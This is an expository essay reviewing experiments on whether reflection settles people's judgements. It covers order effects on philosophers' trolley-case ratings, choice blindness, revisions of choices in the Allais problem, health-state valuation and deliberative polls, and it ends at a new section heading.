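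A person can follow precise rules correctly and still have more than one possible endpoint. This conclusion depends much less on such details, because a single example is enough to show it. Maria's three propositions are such an example, and they involve no weights or random choices. The models can't yet show how often this would happen to someone thinking about a real question with time to reconsider.

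A better test would start with a map of the arguments on a real question, such as whether age should count in rationing treatment. The modeller would give identical simulated people the cases and arguments in different orders, let them reopen earlier decisions, and record how firmly they held each judgement. The modeller would also vary the weights across the full range that people find reasonable. The next step would be to lengthen the reflection and measure how far apart their final views were, counting disagreements about who receives treatment as more serious than disagreements about minor principles.

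If the distance shrank towards zero whatever weights the modeller used, that would be good evidence for a single endpoint. If it levelled off with a few incompatible positions remaining, pluralists would have the better case. If the endpoints depended on the weights or the rules for reconsidering, someone would have to defend one set of weights and rules, on grounds outside the simulation, before asking what people would think on reflection.

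## Do order and accident change people's considered judgements?

Experiments on real people avoid the problem of choosing weights, because participants revise their judgements as they ordinarily would. But experimenters can't rerun a participant as a modeller can rerun Ruth, so they usually divide people into groups at random and give each group the same cases in a different order. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, order must have affected at least some people.

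### Philosophers and the trolley

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, academics in other subjects and people outside universities. In one pair of cases, from the trolley problem that Ruth considered, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar, either by diverting it towards one person (Switch) or by pushing a man into its path (Push). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

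Most people condemn pushing the man whichever case they see first, but order has more effect on their view of flipping the switch. People who see Switch first tend to approve of flipping it and then condemn pushing, while many who see Push first condemn both. Among the philosophers, 73% gave the two actions the same rating if they saw a Push-type case first, compared with 54% if they saw Switch first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

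At the end, the participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

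The gap was wider when a second pair of cases, about moral luck, came in an order that encouraged the same kind of answer. In moral luck cases, people behave identically but with different results, as when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody.

| Philosophers endorsing double effect | Order that made paired cases seem different | Order that made them seem alike |
|---|---|---|
| All, trolley pair only | 62% | 46% |
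| All, both pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics specialists with PhDs, both pairs | 62% | 29% |

An effect on principles matters more than an effect on judgements about cases because a principle also covers cases the person has not yet met. If the order of the cases leads a philosopher to accept double effect, she may later use the doctrine to judge bombing raids or pain relief for dying patients. She may also reject a sound judgement because it conflicts with the doctrine, much as Maria dismissed Tuesday's argument because of the principle she had adopted on Monday. Testing for an effect on principles also gives a fairer comparison. People who rate Switch second have already seen a case that people who rate it first have not, but all the philosophers had seen the same cases by the time they answered the question about double effect.

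Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers in such cases are better at finding principles to justify their judgements than at applying principles consistently. Fitting a principle to one's judgements is half of reflective equilibrium, so it isn't a fault in itself, but the principle can't then serve as a check on those judgements. A philosopher whose judgements and principle agree may feel reassured, even though the order of the questions produced both.

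The results for the other principles were less consistent. The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted a principle about moral luck, but not whether they accepted one that distinguishes harmful acts from harmful omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

### Fifteen seconds to think again

A philosopher might answer a survey carelessly and still have a stable considered view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore asked a random half of their participants to reflect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Those in the reflection group had to wait 15 seconds after each case before answering, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions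 or descriptions of the case. They took a median of 98 seconds over the first case, twice as long as the other group.

Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar. On a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad, flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. Order had much less effect on Push, which averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

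Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argued in *Order effects in moral judgment* that order affects only judgements about actions that people normally accept, and only when the case comes immediately after one in which they reject the action. The large effect on Switch fits this pattern, but the small effect on Push and the slightly larger one on Drop suggest that it has exceptions.

Reflection changed people's answers without making them noticeably less sensitive to order. In the reflection group, 39% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 54% of the other group. Across both groups, 24% rated them the same when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. This 21-point gap suggests that at least a fifth of participants would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

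Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Before the experiment, 77% of the philosophers knew about trolley problems and double effect, and 40% said they had a stable opinion about them. Order affected these philosophers about as much as it affected the others. When Switch came second, the share who gave equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The difference between specialists and others may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialists resist order effects.

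The same participants considered a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when they described how many would be saved. Participants then considered a similar problem about a nuclear accident with the opposite wording, and the answers of the two groups differed less than they had on the first problem.

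David Mandel has suggested that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400". If so, preferring a different programme under each could be rational. But then the wording should have mattered equally in both problems, and it mattered less in the second.

The philosopher Regina Rini finds these results puzzling for another reason. Experts who have answered a question many times should remember their answer, whatever the order of the cases. She suspects that some philosophers have never formed an opinion on trolley cases, or know that their opinions vary and do not rely on them. The 2015 survey asked about stability partly to test this, but professionals may be reluctant to describe their views as unstable.

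Antti Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends ethicists by arguing that their expertise shows when they consider a scenario in its theoretical context and alongside other relevant cases. If he is right, a survey that presents isolated cases for a minute or two would miss much of that expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who has written about trolley cases for decades, would answer differently if the cases were reordered. Their study is good evidence that a minute's reflection doesn't remove order effects, but it provides little evidence about the people who have thought hardest about these cases.

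A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), says that later work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgements about cases. The evidence that order affects which principles they endorse is much weaker. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect if Switch came first and 62% if it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the 2012 result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points in that opposite direction to 6 points in the 2012 direction, so it excludes the 16-point gap found in 2012.

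Unlike the original, the new survey left out the moral luck cases and placed the disease and nuclear problems between the trolley cases and the question about double effect. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing about such research. Their answers showed almost no order effect, but they were too few to rule out the earlier result.

The choice of cases did affect judgements about one principle. Participants also said whether helping several people by harming one was better, worse or the same if the harm was personal and face to face. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. The two groups had considered different cases, so they might have agreed if everyone had considered all three.

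### When an earlier case is evidence about a later one

Order effects need not be mistakes. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees the scowl first. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. An updating effect appears in answers people give partway through, when some have seen more cases than others. A genuine ordering effect appears in answers people give after everyone has seen all the cases.

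They argue that an updating effect is no reason by itself to distrust a judgement, because people may have learned from the earlier case. They think the evidence for genuine ordering effects in philosophical judgements is weak. They also argue that anyone who distrusts every kind of judgement that shows such effects would have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning. A critic can reply that distrust comes in degrees, and that an effect that changes a fifth of people's answers is more worrying than one that slightly changes how long a sound seems to last.

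In probability theory, the order in which someone receives evidence can change her opinion along the way without changing her final opinion. Suppose a detective starts with even odds that a suspect is guilty. A footprint multiplies the odds of guilt by three, and a partial alibi halves them. If she finds the footprint first, the odds go to 3 to 1 and then to 3 to 2. If she hears the alibi first, they go to 1 to 2 and then to 3 to 2.

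The rule is less simple when the evidence is itself uncertain, as moral intuitions usually are. Horne and Livengood mention Jeffrey conditionalization, which deals with such evidence. If *e* is the uncertain evidence and *p* the claim it bears on, the rule is:

new confidence in *p* = (old confidence in *p* given *e* × new confidence in *e*) + (old confidence in *p* given not-*e* × new confidence in not-*e*)

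Suppose one glimpse of a coat leaves a witness 80% confident that it is blue, and another leaves her 30% confident. If each glimpse replaces her previous confidence, she ends with whichever figure came last. If each glimpse instead adjusts her confidence by a fixed factor, the order doesn't affect the result. So even in this case, someone who thinks an order effect is rational has to explain why the later experience should replace the earlier one.

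The rise in Switch's rating from 3.2 to 4.2 is a good test of the reply. It is an updating effect, because people who rated Switch second had already seen Push or Drop. Push might teach someone that saving more lives doesn't always justify killing, which would give her a reason to think worse of flipping the switch. Someone who sees Switch first can learn the same thing from Push, but she has already rated Switch by then, so her rating doesn't show whether she has changed her mind. If the difference came only from learning, it should largely disappear when everyone rates both cases again at the end.

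This explanation is plausible for people who are new to trolley problems, but much less so for philosophers who already knew both cases. They had little to learn from Push, and order affected them just as much. Reading Push might still remind a philosopher of a consideration she had neglected, but a considered view should already have taken it into account.

The reply can't explain the 2012 result on double effect, because all the participants had seen every case before answering, but that is the result that failed to replicate. The well-supported effect of order on judgements about cases may therefore be partly rational, at least among novices, and the effect that would be hardest to defend as rational may not be real.

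*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) offers a model in which people learn what they think by answering questions. Each question works as a small experiment in which a person reflects on her beliefs, and order matters because she expects the answers to two questions to be related. This would make sense of some order effects, but they would still matter to someone like the patient who forms her first view of ventilators while writing a living will.

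### How long a counterexample lasts

Even a reasonable change of mind may be brief. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether one case could change people's agreement with a general principle, and whether the change would last several hours. The principle was that in matters of life and death, people should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. The counterexample was Transplant, in which killing one person for his organs would save five dying patients. Earlier research had found that most people accept the principle and nearly everyone rejects the killing.

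In the first experiment, 195 people read a series of short stories online in the morning. For about half of them, the last story was Transplant. Everyone then marked their agreement with the principle on a slider with no numbers to memorise. They were invited to return about six hours later, and 67 did. Among those 67, the people who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. The change in their ratings over the day was small enough to be due to chance.

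A second experiment began with 373 people and kept 117 for the full analysis. Some of them did not rate the principle until the evening, so they had no morning answer to repeat. If you randomly picked one of these people who had read Transplant and one who had not, the one who had not would agree more strongly with the principle about 67% of the time (50% would mean no effect). People apparently revised their view of the principle before anyone asked them about it. Among those who had also rated it in the morning, the figure was about 80%. The morning question may have strengthened the effect, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

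In both experiments, about two-thirds of the participants did not return. Their first answers did not differ reliably from those of the participants who did, but nobody knows whether their opinions would have lasted as long. The principle's wording is also ambiguous. Someone might first read "whatever means necessary" as referring to great effort or expense, and realise after reading Transplant that it includes killing. She would then agree less with the sentence without having changed her view about killing.

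The experiments show that a case someone happens to read can affect which principles she accepts later that day. They do not show path dependence, because the control group never read Transplant. Under reflective equilibrium, people should lower their confidence in a principle when they meet a counterexample, and the control group might have done so if they had read Transplant the next day.

### Reasons for an opinion one never held

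People can also be wrong about which opinion they started with. In choice blindness, a person fails to notice that someone has changed her answer, and she may then defend the new one. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this for moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a paper survey and used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two statements after they had been rated. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden would then appear to have agreed that it should be allowed.

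The participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. 69% of them missed at least one of the two changes, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Some may have trusted the form more than their memory, or found it awkward to tell a researcher that the form was wrong. Even so, their arguments show how easily people can find reasons for an opinion they did not choose.

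Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly altered some of the answers participants gave to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' answers to the same questions had shifted towards the false ones. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for their supposed views. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same results.

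Giving reasons is a large part of reflection, and here it strengthened the effect of a trick. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes that reflection will remove accidental influences. But the participants explained only the opinion they thought was theirs. If they had also considered the best case for the other side, as wide reflective equilibrium requires, the shift might have been smaller. They also didn't know that their answers had been altered, so they had no reason to reconsider them.

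### Testing one person more than once

In most studies of order effects, people answer within minutes of reading the cases, so a difference between groups could reflect either unsettled opinions or lasting ones. Suppose Maria hears the same arguments about age every Monday, in varying order. If her opinion always follows whichever argument she heard first that day, she has no settled opinion, and the order on any particular Monday has no lasting importance. If she instead keeps the opinion she formed on the first Monday, even after hearing all the arguments again in another order, her final view may depend on the order in which she first heard them.

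An experiment could distinguish them over several sessions. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear the arguments about age and treatment in one of two orders. A month later, half of each group would hear them in the same order again and half in the reverse order. At a later session, everyone would see all the arguments side by side, learn how order can affect judgement and have a chance to revise every answer before saying which principle they accepted. They would return for further sessions until their answers stopped changing.

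If the final answers still depended on the order used at the first session, that would be strong evidence of path dependence. If the answers at each session followed only that day's order, people's opinions would be unsettled. If order stopped mattering once people could compare everything, the earlier differences would have come from incomplete reflection. People who heard the same order twice would show how much opinions drift when the order doesn't change.

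To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 62% versus 46%, the researchers would need about 150 people from each starting order to finish. If only a third came back, as in the Transplant experiments, they would have to recruit about 900 in total. Paying people to return would probably be cheaper than recruiting so many, and it would reduce the risk that only unusually patient people finish.

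## Do people settle when shown inconsistencies in their choices?

Since the 1960s, researchers have let people compare and revise their own answers, mostly in choices between gambles. A participant makes several choices, sees that some of them conflict with a general rule, and can then change the choices, reject the rule or leave the conflict unresolved. This procedure is the closest laboratory counterpart of reflective equilibrium for preferences, with choices in place of particular judgements and the rule in place of a principle. It also makes choice points easy to study, because the experimenter can record whether each person gives up the choices or the rule.

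### The Allais problem

Many of these experiments use a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original prizes, in millions of French francs. Suppose that someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and that each gamble pays as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
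| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A, which makes them rich for certain. They then choose D over C, because D's prize is five times as large and its 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than C's 11%.

These two choices violate the independence axiom. According to this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who chooses A should therefore choose C.

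Independence is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, in which a person gives each prize *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Choosing A over B then means that

*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.89 *u*(100) + 0.01 *u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides gives

0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Choosing D over C means that

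0.10 *u*(500) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(100) + 0.89 *u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) gives

0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(100).

The two results contradict each other, whatever utilities the person has.

Economists later treated the problem as evidence about how people behave. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an argument about rationality, and that he thought a prudent, rational person could choose A and D. The American statistician Leonard Savage had made the conflicting choices himself, but he decided that the axiom was right and changed one of them. "I have corrected an error", he wrote in 1954. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote this remark at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

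Allais and Savage faced the same decision and resolved it in opposite ways. Someone who sides with Savage still has to decide which of the original choices was the mistake, because A and C together satisfy the axiom, and so do B and D.

### Hearing the arguments

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes MacCrimmon's study of business executives, *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968). The executives made their choices, read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. They could then revise their choices. Most of their choices agreed with the postulates either from the start or after the discussion.

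Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got a very different result in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using written arguments and no discussion. In the first experiment, people answered a version of the Allais problem, read an argument for the answer they had not given, and answered again. Few changed their minds, and violating the independence axiom remained the most common pattern. In the second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet in the Allais problem most of them chose as expected utility theory requires. So people's choices could conflict with their principles even when they had just weighed the arguments.

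Several later researchers suspected that MacCrimmon had unintentionally pushed the executives towards the postulates. Someone who spends half an hour with an expert on rational choice may well want to look rational. But a conversation can also clear up misunderstandings that a written paragraph leaves in place, and MacCrimmon covered more principles than independence. We can't tell from comparing the two studies which explanation is right. Herbert Moskowitz, who used written arguments on both sides and real stakes, found a small shift towards expected utility theory.

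### Rules that people chose for themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the experimenter's influence by asking people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles. They could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves. The rule might determine their pay, so agreeing with it just to please the experimenter could cost them money.

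The six axioms included independence and transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom as one they wanted to follow. They then made 33 choices between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that may be due to chance.

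Participants then saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected, and could change the choices, the rule, both or neither. In 47% of 468 conflicts with the axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. When they restored consistency, about four times in five they did it as Savage had, by changing their choices.

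People were less likely to revise their choices to fit independence. They changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts with it, dropped the axiom in 16% and left 47% unresolved. Tiredness may partly explain this. Across the axioms, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, though this rise could be chance. In a version where rejecting a rule cost a dollar, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

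Some people may also have wanted to follow independence in general but make an exception for a particular gamble, much as the promise-keeper who drove her neighbour to hospital added an exception to her principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could only keep a rule or drop it, so some who left a conflict unresolved may have held a more careful principle that they had no way to express.

### Reasons or pressure

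A participant may change her choices because she sees a good reason to, or because she takes the question as a hint that she has done something wrong. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the two main recent methods for testing whether axiom violations are mistakes both involve some "education" or "preaching".

To measure this pressure, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom in the same format. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. There is no good reason to follow such a rule, so people who change their choices to fit it are probably confused, eager to please or fond of rules in general. Only about 10% of participants selected any given opposite. The table gives the percentage of conflicts people resolved in each way, omitting a few less common responses.

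| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six opposites | 20 | 35 | 33 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Opposite of transitivity | 0 | 50 | 23 |
| Independence, laboratory | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31 | 22 | 41 |

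The results for transitivity are hard to explain by pressure. People usually changed their choices to satisfy it, and nobody did so to satisfy its opposite, although there were few conflicts of either kind (41 and 22). For independence, the difference between the two revision rates in the laboratory could be chance, and the online study of 500 people found practically no difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that online participants pay less attention. That may be the reason, but then the online revisions are not evidence that people had understood the case for independence. The same participants did select independence more often than its opposite, by 75% to 25%.

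The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If people revised mainly because they had thought the axiom through, we would expect the more reflective participants to change their choices to fit it at least as often as the others.

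Benjamin and colleagues argue that the opposite rules are too unattractive to be a complete control. They help detect blind obedience but give nobody a serious reason to reject an axiom. A person who sees independence as a neat diagram may not think about how she would feel if she gave up a guaranteed fortune and then drew ticket 1.

A better control would be an attractive rival rule, such as one that favours guaranteed prizes. Experimenters could show some people independence first and others the rival first, in the same format, and then give everyone the arguments for both. If people adopted whichever rule they saw first, the presentation would explain their revisions. If most people came to accept independence regardless of which rule they saw first, the arguments would be the better explanation.

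Experimenters can also let people revise their choices without mentioning a rule. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study in which Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then reconsider some of them. On an index where 1 means full consistency with expected utility theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Some of the movement toward consistency therefore occurs even when nobody tells people a rule, but much of the inconsistency remains.

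### Eight rounds of reconsideration

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. They described the same investments in several ways, for example as two successive coin tosses or as a single draw with a 25% chance of each result. When a student's answers differed, she saw both and said whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either answer, both or neither. Each session had four rounds of reconsideration, two for conflicts between descriptions and two for circular rankings. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned for a second session.

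The returning students revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs to make them consistent. When the experimenters asked them to reconsider pairs that already agreed, they changed only 1.9%, so they weren't just changing answers whenever they were questioned. But this control can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because only the conflicting pairs created any. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording, "but in another question you chose", may have suggested a mistake. For future studies, they propose asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back.

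Over the eight rounds, the students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe one, and the rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. If students had only been trying to please the experimenters, they would probably have removed these inconsistencies too.

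When students revised their choices, they tended to switch to riskier investments. But average risk aversion did not change in a statistical model that separates preferences from random errors, so the students may have favoured risk all along and made fewer errors as they went on. Their answers also did not move towards the ones they had given when the investments were described most simply. Simplifying a question is therefore not a reliable way to find the answer a person would give after reconsidering it.

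Consistency within a session improved much more than agreement between sessions. The students' first answers in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched 72.2%. Random choices between two investments would match about half the time. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but even those who faced the same sums gave matching final answers only 77.7% of the time.

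Benjamin and colleagues see the rise as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions, but say eight rounds were too few for choices to converge. Students who were indifferent between two investments would also give different answers without having changed their minds. Still, if each student had found a single stable set of preferences, her final answers should have matched far more often.

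Students' reasons for revising were also mixed. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. But the second answer also fits the theory that people construct preferences while answering, in which case other questions might have led them to want something else.

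### Orderly values from an arbitrary number

Preferences can be consistent with one another and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which an arbitrary number strongly influenced people's initial valuations of familiar products and simple experiences. In some of the experiments, the number came from the participant's social security number. Later valuations still responded sensibly to differences in quality and quantity.

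Suppose one shopper has a low number in mind and values an ordinary bottle of wine at £10 and a better one at £15. Another has a high number in mind and values the same bottles at £30 and £45. Both would pay more for the better wine, so each shopper's answers are consistent, and she would find nothing to revise if an experimenter showed them to her.

Coherence therefore doesn't show that someone has reached the only preference she could have. It restricts how her answers fit together but can allow more than one starting value, just as the independence axiom allows either A with C or B with D. This would still be true if replications found that arbitrary numbers matter much less than they did in these six experiments.

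Ariely and colleagues also report that experience with a product did not reduce the arbitrariness. This counts against the discovered preference hypothesis, which predicts that practice will weaken such influences.

Showing people two descriptions of a problem together doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden preference. Benjamin and colleagues discuss two studies, by Barbara McNeil and colleagues and by James Druckman, in which people chose between medical or public health programmes whose outcomes were described as lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who chose the risky option was between the shares for each description alone. Druckman treated this result as a preference free of framing. McNeil and colleagues argued more cautiously that if someone chooses differently under each description, the data can't establish what she really prefers. Her choice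 after seeing both may be a compromise between the influences of the two descriptions.

Benjamin and colleagues tested some accidental influences by varying them at random. For example, they drew the investment diagrams upside down for half the students and found no systematic effect on estimated risk aversion. This is only mildly reassuring, because an upside-down diagram gives people much less of a starting point than a suggested price does.

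### Reflecting on the value of health

Health economists ask members of the public how good or bad states of health would be, and governments use the answers to decide which treatments to fund. In the time trade-off method, someone might say that ten years with severe pain would be as good as seven years in full health, which gives severe pain a value of 0.7. People are usually interviewed once, with little time to think, although many have never considered the question before.

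Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019), in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, gave people time to reflect and discuss their answers. They used the time trade-off with EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that describes health in terms such as mobility and pain, and explored participants' reasoning. They concluded that such reflection and deliberation were unlikely to change the values much in any systematic way. Participants who disagreed accepted that others held different opinions but didn't adopt them.

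This is good news for a government that needs an average, since a longer, more expensive interview would probably produce similar figures. It is weaker evidence that individuals had settled preferences, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Karimi and colleagues also found that people remained unsure of their values and of how relevant their own experiences were.

A changed answer would have been ambiguous too. *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations* explains that if people already have preferences about health, a changed answer is a sign of unreliable measurement, but if they construct preferences while thinking and talking, it is a result of deliberation. Stable answers would be ambiguous as well because, like the wine bidder's steady bids, they may only be a habit.

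## Do deliberating groups reach the same conclusions?

The participants in Karimi and colleagues' study listened to one another and mostly kept their own views about health. Political scientists have organised longer discussions, on subjects from crime to foreign policy, in which people often change their minds. Each event usually involves a dozen or more small groups discussing the same question, so these studies give some evidence about whether a different group, or the same group on a different day, would have reached the same view.

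### What a deliberative poll measures

Most of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Those who accept receive a booklet with the main arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, the researchers randomly assign them to small groups, where trained moderators keep the discussion civil and try to make sure every argument in the booklet is heard. The groups also question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the initial questions again.

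While an ordinary poll measures the opinions people already have, Farrar and colleagues say that a deliberative poll measures the opinions people would have if they knew more and thought more. They say it gives a glimpse of what the whole public would think if it deliberated to the same degree. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) describe the method as turning a thought experiment into a real one. Rawls asked his readers to imagine people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. His conclusions depend on what he assumed about those people, whereas researchers running a deliberative poll can observe what real people do.

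A real deliberative event has one booklet, one panel of experts and one weekend, so its designers have to assume that another weekend would have given much the same result. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, make the stronger assumption that each person has a full-consideration attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and thought. They take this to be the attitude that best fits her values and interests, and they say that good deliberation moves her towards it. They don't try to measure it, and say that they need only posit that it exists. Anyone who doubts that reflection has a single endpoint will doubt that each person has just one such attitude.

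Reruns of a deliberative poll would differ somewhat even without path dependence, because different people would turn up. In one poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, researchers interviewed 1,032 people and 133 came. About 61% of the participants had a college degree, compared with 34% of the voting population. With so few people, a result of 60% in favour of a policy also has a margin of sampling error of about eight points either way. To detect path dependence, researchers have to split one sample at random and give each half a different discussion.

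### Two issues in either order

Farrar and colleagues had 16 small groups discuss two issues in New Haven in 2002. One was whether to expand, maintain or end service at the local airport. The other was whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. A town could keep all its revenue, seek a voluntary agreement with its neighbours, share because the state offered incentives, or share because the state required it. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues again.

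The table gives average preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means a preference for the option named first. "Optional sharing" combines voluntary agreements and state incentives.

| Preference | First topic | Before | After one session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional sharing over no sharing | Tax sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Optional sharing over no sharing | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
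| Optional sharing over compulsory sharing | Tax sharing | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Optional sharing over compulsory sharing | Airport | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Expanding the airport over ending service | Tax sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Expanding the airport over ending service | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

On the first measure, the two halves were about 0.25 apart after one session, when only one of them had discussed tax sharing, and 0.02 apart by the end. In each half, the option that would have beaten every other in a two-way vote changed from state incentives to a voluntary agreement while that half was discussing the issue. The order of the topics seems to have made little lasting difference, at least on this question.

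The final gap on the airport looks larger, at 0.19, but the halves already differed by 0.08 before the weekend. The remaining 0.11 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it would have missed a 0.2 effect of order on the final airport ratings about half the time.

New Haven was also an easy test because the order of two separate issues matters only if discussing one affects how people think about the other, and an airport has little to do with tax sharing. Maria's view about age and treatment, by contrast, depended on the order of two arguments about the same question. The New Haven participants could also revisit both issues on Sunday, after they had heard everything. Their final answers are good evidence that swapping the topics would not have changed the outcome much, but they don't show what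 would have happened if half the groups had heard the case for tax sharing a day before the case against it.

People changed their minds less about the airport than about sharing tax revenue. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already done much of their thinking about the airport. Depending on how good the public debate had been, they may have been close to the views they would hold with full information or stuck a long way from them. In both cases they would hardly have moved over the weekend, so an opinion that survives a discussion isn't necessarily the endpoint of reflection.

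Farrar and colleagues also mention two ways in which discussion might change a participant's opinion. She may see more clearly which policy serves the values and interests she already has, or she may come to weigh her values differently, for example by caring more about the whole region and less about her own town. The first would be a discovery about her existing preferences, while the second would change them, and the result might then depend on what moved her. To tell which is more common, they propose checking whether participants' opinions become easier or harder to predict from facts such as income and home town. They should become easier to predict if discovery is more common, and harder if reweighting is.

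### Different companions and moderators

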